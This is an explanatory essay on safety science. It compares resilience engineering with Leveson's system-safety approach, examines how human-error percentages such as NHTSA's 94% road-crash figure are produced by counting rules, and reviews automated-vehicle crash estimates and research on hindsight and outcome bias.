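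Recorder data is better evidence than an interview because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it doesn't show why the speed was high to begin with. The crew may have been helping a controller keep traffic moving, or correcting its own earlier choice. If the crew caused the problem, an automated system that never selected the high speed would have had nothing to correct.

Holbrook and colleagues also questioned 12 tower controllers. Ten said they showed resilient performance at least once in every session at their position, but the researchers had just given them a presentation on resilience, which may have encouraged the answer. More informatively, nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no written policy or procedure specified.

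### Woods and the limits of adaptation

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who wrote several papers with Cook in the 1990s, argues that every system has a limit to what it can handle, because its resources are finite and its surroundings keep changing. Some systems are *brittle* and collapse soon after they pass that limit. Others can stretch when a surprise comes, because they have adaptive capacity in reserve. Woods calls this ability *graceful extensibility*.

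When more patients arrive at a hospital emergency department than it has beds for, staff can treat people in corridors, call in colleagues and postpone less urgent work. Each step uses up some of the department's reserves. If patients keep coming, the department may seem to cope until its reserves are gone and then fail quickly. The leaking tank behaves the same way, except that in the emergency department people hide the trouble by compensating for it.

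Operators' ability to make up for a bad design complicates the argument that they keep systems safe. Managers who see the work getting done may not realise that staff are compensating for the design, so they have no reason to fix it. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that regularly compensating for design flaws increases operators' workload and leaves the system vulnerable to surprises.

Managers also tend to use up any spare capacity they can see. If a new device saves pilots time, the airline can let them keep that time or schedule more flights. Resilience researchers call this tendency the law of stretched systems. If they are right, an operator's spare time helps keep a system safe, even though it looks like waste to an accountant.

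### What the arrival finding shows

Defenders of the operator often cite a NASA study of arrivals at American airports. Researchers compared the tracks of more than 10 million flights into 32 airports with the published arrival procedures, which give a sequence of points to fly over and limits on height and speed. Only 12.4% of the flights met the published profile in full, passing within 300 feet of each height restriction and staying within a mile of the route's centreline.

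Nearly 88% of flights left the profile and landed safely, which Holbrook and colleagues use to show how far work-as-done can be from work-as-imagined. They suggested that crews may have had good reasons for leaving the profile, such as avoiding storms, but said the reasons remained an open question. They did not claim that these adaptations kept the flights safe.

The figure is low partly because only flights that met every requirement count as compliant. If an arrival had 12 requirements and flights met each one 84% of the time, independently of the others, only about 12% of flights would meet them all. A flight that missed one height restriction by 400 feet counts as non-compliant, just like one that left the route.

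The data also don't show who decided to deviate. Stewart and Matthews, in *Objective Assessment Method for RNAV STAR Adherence*, applied a similar method to 24 airports and warned that they did not know what controllers had told the pilots. At some points, aircraft that missed the height restriction were often off by a multiple of 1,000 feet, which suggests controllers had assigned them another height. Flights to Atlanta skipped one point 89% of the time, and on the busiest route most of them seem to have been sent straight to a later point. These pilots were probably following instructions. The controllers were adapting, but perhaps to save time or keep traffic moving rather than to avoid danger.

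Some deviations are errors that engineers want to remove, and an aircraft that leaves its expected path may come too close to another. Stewart and Matthews also read 377 reports that pilots had filed about these arrivals. Of the cases where an aircraft was at the wrong height, 35% involved confusion over the autopilot or flight computer, and 26% involved controllers' communications or changes to the route. Pilots choose which events to report, so these shares may not hold for all flights.

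Even knowing all the reasons would leave the effect on accidents unclear. Holbrook and colleagues quote a rate of two fatal accidents per 10 million commercial jet flights, so the whole dataset would contain about two such accidents. That is too few to show whether flights that kept to the profile were safer than flights that left it.

In *Variables Influencing RNAV STAR Adherence*, Stewart, Matthews and colleagues concluded that some procedures are not flexible enough for the variation in normal operations. They found that how often flights missed height restrictions varied with how steep the path was, how much room the restriction allowed and where routes merged. Flights left the route sideways in response to merging traffic and the rate of arrivals, among other things. These findings support the claim that someone has to adapt, but they do not show whether each adaptation made the flight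 safer.

### Whether adapting takes a person on the spot

The strongest part of the case for operators is that designs and procedures leave gaps, so a system that has to keep working needs some way to adjust as it runs. The claim that only a person at the controls can make those adjustments needs a separate argument and is harder to defend.

Machines can already cope with events that nobody predicted individually. An autopilot holds its altitude through each gust because its designers planned for gusts in general. Cook wrote that adapting often means choosing a well-rehearsed routine. If engineers can specify the routine and the signs that call for it, they may be able to automate both choosing it and carrying it out. People have the advantage when the kind of problem is new, and Cook thought operators sometimes invent new responses. None of these writers measured how often new kinds of problems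 arise.

Some gaps in a system don't need an operator to improvise. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, as it is in many factories but not in an aircraft in flight. If a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. She expected people always to have a substantial part in automated systems because automating some tasks costs more than it is worth and the public won't accept dangerous systems with no human component, but both of those conditions could change.

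People outside the cockpit can also adapt the system. The controllers rerouted arrivals from the ground, and engineers correct designs between flights. A company could therefore remove the operator and keep some human adaptability, as long as the remaining people had enough information and time to act.

Operators don't always make up for a system's failures. Reason describes an 18-year-old hospital patient who died after two junior doctors injected the cancer drug vincristine into his spine instead of a vein. Many of the hospital's safeguards had already failed, so the two doctors were the last defence. One of them asked whether the drug was really meant for the spine, but his supervisor, three days into the job, did not grasp why the question mattered. A syringe that couldn't connect to a spinal needle would have stopped them.

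Defenders can answer that such a syringe deals with one known error, and that any automatic safeguard will eventually encounter a case outside its limits. But Woods's argument also applies to people, who are finite too. An operator is most useful as a backup when her limits differ from the machine's. For instance, she may be able to look out of the window or telephone someone in the plant to check a reading that she and the machine both rely on.

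## Systems engineers who reject the choice

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, rejects the choice between engineering operators out and relying on them, because she thinks safety depends on how people, equipment and organisations work together. The drug vincristine, for example, must never be injected into the spine. Most people in the dispute would count a syringe that won't fit a spinal needle as engineering, and a supervisor who knows the rule as the human contribution. Leveson counts both as design, because a hospital designs its training and handovers just as a manufacturer designs a syringe.

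Leveson works in system safety, a tradition that American engineers developed for missiles and military aircraft in the 1950s. Engineers in this tradition start by identifying *hazards*, states that can lead to a loss, such as two aircraft flying too close together, and look for ways to keep the system out of them. This is different from making each part reliable. A gun that fires whenever someone pulls the trigger is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but it is dangerous only in the mall. A hospital laboratory can analyse a blood sample correctly, and the patient can still come to harm because the result never reached the doctor. An analyst who only estimates how often each part fails will tend to miss accidents in which every part worked as designed.

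### Safety as a control problem

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) treats safety as a problem of control, by which she means anything that keeps behaviour within safe limits, including interlocks, orders, regulation, incentives and workplace culture. Her basic unit is a loop in which a controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, takes actions that affect a process and gets feedback about the results. To choose an action, the controller needs a model of how the process works and its current state. This model consists of stored data and rules in software, or beliefs in a person.

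| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Nurse preparing a patient for surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The temperature of the house | The patient's preparation |
| Model | The target temperature and the latest reading | Which drugs this operation requires, and who gives them |
| Action | Turn the heating on or off | Give a drug or not |
| Feedback | The next reading | The handover conversation and the electronic record |

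Accidents often happen because the model no longer matches the process. A thermostat on a sunny wall registers a warm house and leaves the heating off while the other rooms are cold. The thermostat isn't broken, so an identical replacement would do the same.

In *Safety-III*, a later paper about health care, Leveson (2026) describes a real case with the same structure. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient was harmed. A conventional investigation would name her omission as the root cause. But she had never given the drug in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, but nobody had told her. The doctor and nurse didn't discuss the drug at the handover because they had never needed to. The electronic record did not specify who should give it, and everyone assumed that someone else had. The hospital had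 no procedure for checking, and staff could not easily see from the record that the patient had not received it.

The nurse acted sensibly on what she believed, and nothing she saw or heard could have corrected her belief. The same thing happened three times before investigators analysed it with Leveson's methods. Disciplining the first nurse would not have protected the next patient, because the next nurse would have had the same information. The hospital needed to change its handovers, its record and how it introduced new operations. If the nurse had known about the drug and forgotten it, her model would have been right, but the loop would still have lacked a check to reveal the omission in time.

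Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has applied this approach to artificial intelligence. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he lists four ways a controller can go wrong: it can take an unsafe action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or continue an action for too long or too short a time. One of his examples is a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla running on its Autopilot system hit a truck crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Federal investigators found that both drivers had made errors, but also that the system could not identify the crossing truck and that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that Tesla should either have made sure the car could detect such trucks or restricted the system to conditions in which missing one would not be dangerous.

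Managers and regulators are controllers too, and their models can also be wrong. Leveson's example is the space shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003 after insulating foam from its fuel tank damaged its heat protection. Budget cuts had reduced the shuttle programme's purchasing power by 40% over the previous decade. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more often, and managers cut back safety work. No accident followed immediately, so the cuts seemed harmless and managers had reason to make more. Reason's Swiss cheese model also places organisational weaknesses behind the final failure, but Leveson emphasises that a single pressure can weaken every safeguard at once, much as one broken sensor can disable both protections on a tank.

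### The quarrel with Safety-I and Safety-II

Leveson wrote *Safety III* to attack Hollnagel's account of her profession. Hollnagel describes Safety-I as an approach in which managers mostly react after something has gone wrong, see people mainly as a hazard and try to suppress variation in how they work. Leveson calls this a straw man and says she has not seen it in 40 years of safety engineering, except perhaps in a few of the least sophisticated organisations.

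She has good evidence that engineers have long tried to prevent accidents before they happen. In 1868 the American patent office granted a patent for an interlocking guard on a machine for bottling carbonated water. Under safety standards published in 1914, designers were to define a machine's hazards and then remove them by design.

Leveson's evidence is weaker on how engineers regard operators. She says they keep people in systems because people can adapt, and that companies mostly replace operators to save money or because trained staff are scarce. That fits Wisk's commercial reasons for self-flying aircraft, but Uber also argued for removing pilots on safety grounds. Hollnagel wrote that engineers describe human successes and failures the same way they describe those of equipment, and Leveson asked for an example. Human reliability analysis is one. Leveson distrusts the probabilities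 it produces for complex systems, but many engineers use them.

She also agrees with Hollnagel that people in workplace safety, which deals with employee injuries such as falls and strains, often blame the workers. She concedes that most safety engineers still explain accidents as chains of events. Hollnagel's Safety-I is therefore a fair description of the tradition Heinrich founded but a poor one of how engineers design airliners.

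Leveson makes a better case against Safety-II itself. "Things that go right" can include many things unrelated to safety. A chemical plant might produce more and pollute more in the same month, so more goes right and more also goes wrong. The definition of resilience is also a problem. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, quote five engineering definitions and conclude that resilience is still poorly defined and hard to measure.

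She also argues that people can learn the wrong lesson from success. If a shortcut causes an accident once in every 1,000 uses, a team that takes it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no accident, and may conclude that the shortcut is safe. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw led to a massive overdose. This is a strong objection to treating an uneventful day as proof of safe work, but a weaker one to the approach of Holbrook's NASA team, which looked for moments of rising risk within flights that ended well.

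Her most serious criticism is that Safety-II goes back to relying on operators. She calls it "a giant step backward" because it concentrates on how people adapt and neglects the design that helps them adapt or prevents them from doing so. She compares it to older practices in industries that had many accidents and usually blamed the operators. If a hospital counts on nurses to notice whatever its procedures miss, it has less reason to improve the procedures, and a nurse who doesn't notice is easy to blame. Some defenders of the operator, including Holbrook and colleagues, share this concern.

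Leveson is equally critical of research on high-reliability organisations. She says organisations that followed its principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A few cases, whether these accidents or the admired aircraft carriers, can't show whether the principles help or do harm.

### What Hollnagel and others answer

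In 2012, Hollnagel described Safety-II as a new perspective on the same events and wrote that it "is not intended to be a replacement of Safety-I" (quoted in Kronlöf, 2021, *Safety-II and the misleading debate about right and wrong*). The Flight Safety Foundation reports that he does not blame Safety-I practices for holding back progress. Holbrook's team at NASA similarly called the two approaches complementary.

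This weakens Leveson's charge, since a company could study ordinary work and still design out hazards. She replies that it makes the book more puzzling, because Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking successful practices and then recommends keeping them. Hollnagel did want to end some practices. He said in 2017 that he would be delighted if root cause analysis, the search for the single underlying cause of an accident, disappeared. Leveson agrees, writing in her comparison of the approaches that there is no such thing as a root cause.

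Other researchers support parts of Leveson's complaint without adopting her whole position. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observes that Hollnagel invented the label Safety-I and that people outside the Safety-II community rarely use it, so the debate has only one party. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, uses the label but defends Safety-I in health care, arguing that it should not be dismissed just because measures hospitals adopt in its name often depart from the systems thinking behind it. If she is right, some of what Hollnagel criticises is bad practice that Leveson would criticise too.

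Leveson's own theory has also drawn objections. Leveson (2013), in *Sorry about message just sent*, quotes a critic on an engineers' mailing list who thought it was a mistake to redefine "cause", a concept that had served science well for centuries. But her account of the nurse doesn't need a new definition. If someone had told the nurse about the drug, she would probably have given it, so the missing message was a cause in the ordinary sense. Leveson instead changes how far investigators look for causes.

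### People and machines as one joint system

Hollnagel and Woods proposed in 1983 that designers treat a person and a machine as a single system that uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change what it does. They were objecting to designers who analyse the two separately and then connect them, as someone might when reading the Fitts list literally. They later called the combined system a *joint cognitive system*. A driver and a car form one, and for some purposes a researcher might include the road and its signs.

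Leveson also argues for studying the whole system, but she divides it differently. She has described cases in which an autopilot masked a failing engine, much as the controller masked the leak in Bainbridge's tank, until the pilots had too little time to diagnose the problem. In her analysis, the pilots and the autopilot are two controllers, and the pilots had a wrong model of the engine. Hollnagel and Woods would treat the pilots and the autopilot as one controller that lost control, and would ask how well the two coordinated. Both analyses might lead to recommending a display that shows how much the autopilot is compensating.

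The approaches differ more in when and how to look for trouble. Leveson wants engineers to list the hazardous states at the start of a project and design limits that keep the system out of them. Researchers on joint systems spend more effort watching people work, because they expect to find arrangements that no designer listed. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues contrast managing safety by "centralized control", which they identify with Safety-I, with "guided adaptability". Leveson would dispute the contrast, since control in her sense includes giving people the means to adapt.

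According to Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), a blog post comparing the two schools, Leveson believes that depending on human adaptation is itself dangerous, while resilience engineers believe it is inevitable. In her papers, though, she writes that engineers never foresee everything and rely on operators when procedures turn out to be unsafe. Both schools therefore expect people to fill some gaps, but Leveson thinks designers could close many more of them.

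### Whether a task needs a person

Leveson argues that an operator can rescue a system only if its design meets three conditions, which she adapts from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. The operator must be able to see that something is wrong, have accurate information in time to use it, and have an action available that will help. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the nuclear plant's basements, and the operators lost most of their instruments. The running reactors had already shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the operators lacked the power to cool them. Leveson mistakenly writes that the loss of instruments prevented them from shutting down the reactor, but she is right that skill and willingness were of limited use without working equipment.

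These conditions also apply to software. A program that used the same outdated drug list to prepare patients would have left out the same drug, but with a current list it might have ordered it. An analyst can therefore use Leveson's model to improve either kind of controller without learning which is safer for the job. For the tank with an interlock, the analyst might recommend giving the operator a level gauge that doesn't share the interlock's sensor. The decision to have an operator would still depend on estimated failure rates, which Leveson puts little trust in.

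She does give general reasons for keeping people. People can handle events that designers did not expect, and even unstable military aircraft, which only a computer can adjust quickly enough to keep flying, have pilots to manage the automation. She also notes that pilotless drones have a surprisingly poor safety record, though military users accept risks that airlines would not. In 2020 she said that fully automated cars might be an exception to engineers' habit of treating people as an asset, and that it was unclear how successful the cars would be.

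When a person and a computer share a task, designers also have to decide which can overrule the other. After an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, its computers treated it as still airborne and did not let the pilots use reverse thrust to slow down. Giving people final authority also carries risks. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain. Leveson calls the question of final authority very difficult and offers no general answer. She points out that if designers could always tell a right action from a wrong one, they could automate the action and would not need an operator.

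## What the human-error percentages count

Arguments for taking operators out of a system often start with a percentage. The best-known claims are that drivers cause 94% of American road crashes, that human error plays a part in up to 80% of air accidents, and that workers' unsafe acts cause 88% of industrial accidents. Each percentage comes from people sorting accident records by cause, so it depends on their sorting rule as well as on what happened.

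### Where the 94% comes from

The road figure comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a short statistical summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It draws on a survey that Congress authorised partly to help engineers develop devices that prevent crashes.

According to NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), researchers listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before it was cleared. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance had set out for it, the police were still there and at least one car or other light vehicle needed towing. The researchers interviewed drivers and witnesses and recorded at least 600 items about the people, vehicles, road and weather. According to Singh's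 *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey Data Book* (2008), they investigated 6,949 crashes between 2005 and 2007 but left 1,479 out of the national estimates, because those crashes dated from the survey's start-up months or did not meet all its criteria. Statisticians weighted the other 5,470 to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide.

The researchers treated each crash as a simple chain of events. They identified the event that made the crash unavoidable, such as a car drifting over the lane line, and then chose a *critical reason*, the immediate reason for that event. They normally chose one per crash and assigned it to a driver, a vehicle, or the road and weather. Other conditions that might have raised the risk, such as a wet road or a tired driver, were listed as associated factors and do not affect the 94%.

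The researchers assigned the critical reason to drivers in 94% of crashes (±2.2 percentage points), to vehicles in 2%, and to the environment in 2%. In the rest, they could not tell. In the same summary, NHTSA wrote that the critical reason is often the last failure in the chain and "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". It had also conceded in its 2008 report that choosing a single reason can be subjective.

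Two crashes on wet roads show how much can depend on that choice. In one, a woman driving a pickup truck tried to overtake a minivan in the rain, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, and she felt the back of the truck slip. The researchers assigned the critical reason to her, for driving too fast for the conditions. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a Toyota Camry with no tread on its rear tyres, which hit standing water on a bend, spun and struck a utility pole. The researchers assigned the critical reason for that crash to the tyres and listed the driver's speed as an associated factor. Both decisions may be defensible, since the pickup's driver was accelerating and the Camry was travelling near the speed limit. But better tyres might have prevented either crash,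 and only the Camry's crash counts towards the 2% attributed to vehicles.

This method will usually assign the critical reason to the driver. The *Report to Congress on the Large Truck Crash Causation Study* (2006) from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucking, used the same kind of coding. It explains that unless the vehicle or road fails catastrophically, "the driver is effectively the last party who can intervene to avoid a crash". A worn tyre or an overgrown road sign comes earlier in the chain of events, so a rule that selects the last failure tends to miss it.

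When the researchers in the truck study assigned the critical reason to a truck, they chose its driver 87% of the time and the vehicle 10% of the time. They also found brake problems on 29% of all the trucks, including those that were not assigned the critical reason. They did not judge whether each problem contributed to the crash, so the 29% can't be added to the vehicles' share. Some of these problems probably lengthened a stop that ended in a collision.

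Vehicle faults also count only if someone finds them. In the car survey, nobody inspected the vehicles in detail, and researchers relied mainly on what they could see from outside, such as tyres. NHTSA warned that its vehicle figures might therefore not reflect the role of internal faults. In the truck study, a state inspector checked each truck's brakes, tyres, fuel system and other critical parts. This difference in inspection may explain some of the gap between 10% and 2%, but not all of it, because trucks and cars also fail in different ways.

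### How the 94% became a cause

NHTSA left out the warning on its own website. In a section promoting automated vehicles, it stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", according to TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. This presented the critical reason as a cause and misdescribed the sample as serious crashes. In Singh's tables, about a fifth of the weighted crashes killed or incapacitated someone, and in another fifth the police reported no injury.

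In testimony to Maine's legislature, a member of the public cited the 94% figure and the 2% figure for mechanical failure while arguing that no data showed vehicle safety inspections make roads safer. The survey behind both figures did not include detailed vehicle inspections.

Some officials at the agency had been more careful. Smith reports in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* that several told him they deliberately avoided mentioning causation when they discussed critical reasons.

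In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, publicly called on the Department of Transportation to stop using the 94 percent figure. She called it dangerous because it relieved everyone except the driver, including the department itself, of responsibility. NHTSA promised to reword its website, and Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022) reports that the agency removed the figure within days. Homendy told Streetsblog that developers of automated vehicles had been using the figure to claim that their cars would fix the problem.

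Homendy was right about the wording but didn't offer a better number, and there is strong evidence that road users' errors play a part in most crashes. Smith lists several older studies. American researchers found in 1979 that human errors and deficiencies were a definite or probable cause of at least 90% of the crashes they examined. A 1980 British study named impairment or the errors of drivers or pedestrians as the main contributory factor in 95%. A 2001 American study found that drivers' behaviour had caused or contributed to 99%. The researchers used different rules and all arrived at high figures.

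Better vehicles and roads can prevent many crashes that would otherwise be attributed to driver error. Many of the skids that electronic stability control prevents, for example, would have been recorded as driver errors because the driver took a bend too fast or steered too sharply.

### Air accidents and factory accidents

The aviation figure uses a looser rule, under which human error need only be one factor among several. *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, attributes 70% to 80% of civil and military air accidents to human error, citing three earlier studies. An accident would count if an engine failed and the pilot then shut down the wrong one.

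Wiegmann and Shappell's own study covered accidents at American scheduled carriers between 1990 and 1996. It included only the 119 accidents that investigators had attributed at least partly to the aircrew. The investigators had listed 319 human causal factors for these accidents, or nearly three each. Wiegmann and Shappell sorted the factors using a scheme based on Reason's model, which covers managers and supervisors as well as crews.

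| Category | Share of the 119 accidents with at least one such factor |
|---|---|
| Skill-based errors, such as missing an item on a checklist | 60% |
| Poor coordination within the crew or with others | 29% |
| Decision errors | 29% |
| Violations of rules | 27% |
| Perceptual errors, such as misjudging height at night | 14% |

These shares add up to well over 100% because one accident can appear in several rows. Someone campaigning for better teamwork training could cite the 29% while someone selling cockpit automation cites the 60%, and both would be counting some of the same accidents. The study can't show what share of all accidents involve the crew, since it included only accidents that did.

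The choice of accidents also affects whose errors count. Wiegmann and Shappell left out accidents due solely to maintenance errors, because they were studying crews. A mechanic who fits a part wrongly has also made a human error, but removing the pilots would not prevent it.

Only 16% of the accidents involved a supervisory or organisational failure. Wiegmann and Shappell thought such failures might matter less in airlines than Reason's model implied, or that investigators might rarely identify them. They classified only the causes that investigators had written down, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

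Heinrich's figure for industry, like the road survey's, counts one main cause per accident. In the late 1920s he went through about 75,000 accident records from insurers and factory owners and attributed 88% of the accidents to unsafe acts, 10% to unsafe physical or mechanical conditions, and 2% to causes nobody could have prevented. If a worker reached into an unguarded press, both the reach and the missing guard contributed, but the accident could go under only one heading. Employers had supplied many of the records, and they may have preferred to report careless workers rather than dangerous machines. Despite these percentages, Heinrich wanted factories to remove physical hazards.

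### Ten crashes and three percentages

Investigators can agree on every fact and still report different percentages because they use different counting rules. The ten crashes below are invented to compare three such rules. Under the first, investigators count only the last failure before the crash. Under the second, they count every failure they think raised the risk. Under the third, they count a failure only if the crash would not have happened without it.

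| Crash | Last event | Any contributing factor | Removal would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver reads a text and hits a stopped car | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2. Driver falls asleep and leaves the road | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3. Driver runs a red light | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 4. Driver takes a wet bend too fast on bald tyres | Driver | Driver, vehicle | Driver, vehicle |
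| 5. Driver slightly over the limit slides off a badly built bend, as a car at the limit would have | Driver | Driver, road | Road |
| 6. Driver brakes late, but the worn brakes could not have stopped the car in time anyway | Driver | Driver, vehicle | Vehicle |
| 7. Driver, chatting, pulls out in front of a car that a hedge had hidden | Driver | Driver, road | Road |
| 8. Brakes fail after the driver has ignored a warning light for a month | Vehicle | Driver, vehicle | Driver, vehicle |
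| 9. Driver, chatting, passes a stop sign hidden by leaves | Road | Driver, road | Road |
| 10. A faulty new tyre bursts | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| **Share involving the driver** | **70%** | **90%** | **50%** |

A sound vehicle or a better road would have prevented seven of the ten crashes, and a driver who made no error would have prevented five. The last-event figures are 70% for drivers, 20% for vehicles and 10% for roads. Because these add up to 100%, a reader might mistake them for a division of blame and conclude that the vehicle and the road matter in only three crashes out of ten.

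Crash 9 resembles a real one in NHTSA's 2008 report, in which a driver passed a stop sign completely covered by leaves. The researchers listed her inattention as an associated factor and assigned the critical reason to the road. If they had counted every contributing factor, the crash would have been added to the total for driver error, though an attentive driver could not have seen the sign either.

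The removal rule comes closest to what someone choosing a remedy needs to know. It is also the hardest to apply, because investigators have to judge what would have happened otherwise when they already know how things turned out.

Even the 50% figure doesn't show how many crashes a driverless car would prevent. Software doesn't read texts or fall asleep, and it would probably stop at the red light. Someone would still have to act on the warning about the failing brakes. At the hidden junction, the software might edge out slowly enough to avoid a crash that even a careful driver would have had. Replacing the driver can therefore prevent more or fewer crashes than drivers' errors account for.

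### Shares and rates

The share of accidents attributed to human error also doesn't measure how often people err. Americans were driving about 3 trillion miles a year at the time of the car survey, so crashes of the kind it covered happened roughly once every 3.4 million miles. If drivers, vehicles and roads had each caused a tenth as many crashes, the share would still have been 94%. Most lapses don't end in a crash, and the survey didn't record those.

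The share of accidents involving human error can rise even while people improve. Wiegmann and Shappell note that air accidents due solely to mechanical failure had fallen markedly over 40 years, while those due at least partly to human error had fallen much more slowly. Suppose an airline industry has 100 accidents a year, half purely mechanical and half involving human error. If better engines cut the first group to 10 and better training cuts the second to 40, the share involving human error rises from 50% to 80%, though there are fewer such accidents.

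A long list of factors recorded in crashes doesn't show which ones raise the risk. In the truck study, the factor researchers recorded most often for drivers was prescription drug use, at 26%. That would suggest a danger only if truck drivers who hadn't crashed took such drugs less often, and the study covered only crashes. To find out, researchers need to compare drivers who crashed with similar drivers who didn't.

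### What would a driverless car have prevented?

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, used the car survey to estimate the effect of replacing human drivers. They reexamined the case files and sorted the drivers' contributions into five kinds: failing to perceive a hazard, mispredicting what others would do, making a poor decision such as speeding, handling the car badly, and being incapacitated by drink, illness or sleep.

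They assumed that driverless cars would see better than people and could not become incapacitated, but would otherwise make the same mistakes. Such cars would prevent the 23% of crashes in which the only driver-related factor was a failure to perceive something, and the 10% that involved incapacitation. The other 67% could still happen. Poor decisions played a part in 41% of all crashes, bad handling in 23% and wrong predictions in 17%, with some crashes involving more than one.

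Some of the calculation's assumptions favored self-driving cars. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains that the calculation assumed every vehicle on the road would drive itself, with sensors that work perfectly and systems that never malfunction. It also assumed, to the cars' disadvantage, that they would speed and break traffic laws as often as people do. A chart in IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) shows that the remaining two-thirds include 2% due to vehicle failure and 4% with unknown causes.

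An industry group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, objected to the harsh assumption. Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020) reports its reply that, by the study's own figures, about 72% of crashes were avoidable, including those caused by speeding and breaking traffic laws. The disagreement is about what companies will program their cars to do. A developer can make a car obey every speed limit, but its passengers may want to keep up with the traffic. Mueller and colleagues had themselves concluded that designers would have to put safety ahead of passengers' preferences when the two conflicted.

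The one-third figure showed how little driverless cars would gain from better eyesight and sobriety alone. It was not a forecast of their performance, and researchers now have crash records from real driverless cars to use instead.

Neither the 33% nor the 72% counts crashes that drivers now avoid but software might not, or new crashes that software might cause. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. According to IIHS, its automated driving system at first had difficulty identifying her at the side of the road, then did not predict that she would cross, and failed to carry out the right evasive manoeuvre. A survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007 can't show how often software will make errors like these.

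## How judging after the outcome distorts blame and credit

An investigator knows that a crash happened, but the driver had to act without knowing that it would. Psychologists have found that knowing the outcome changes people's judgment of how foreseeable an accident was and how well the operator acted, even when they try to set that knowledge aside.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, after an event, to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, Israeli students read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. One group was not told how the war ended, while four other groups were each told that a different ending was the true one. All five groups then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the account.

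In one version, students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff repeated the test with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta. In all 24 comparisons, people rated an outcome as more likely when they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this detail 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, and those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11. Similarly, an alarm that was one of a dozen on a busy shift can look like the obvious warning once investigators know which pipe burst.

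People who learn how a war ended may reasonably revise their view of such wars, so rating that ending as more likely isn't always a mistake. But Fischhoff also asked students who knew the ending to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told. When he asked others who knew the ending to guess the answers of students who had not been told, the gap was 8.7 points. An investigator deciding what a pilot should have foreseen faces the same task.

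Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one successful replication in 2021, with 890 participants, and failed ones in 2024 and 2025. Fischhoff writes in his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), that later studies found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. The bias probably exists, but its size in any particular investigation is hard to know.

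### Outcome bias

People who estimate the odds correctly can still judge a decision by its result. To isolate this *outcome bias*, Baron and Hershey (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988) told participants the odds. Twenty American undergraduates rated a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, and seven said it should not.

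In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with a much larger sample, 692 people recruited online instead of 20 students. Each participant saw only one ending. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most thought the outcome should count, so part of this gap reflects what they considered fair. But the 44 who thought it shouldn't count also rated the decision higher after a success, at 1.71 compared with 0.96 after a failure.

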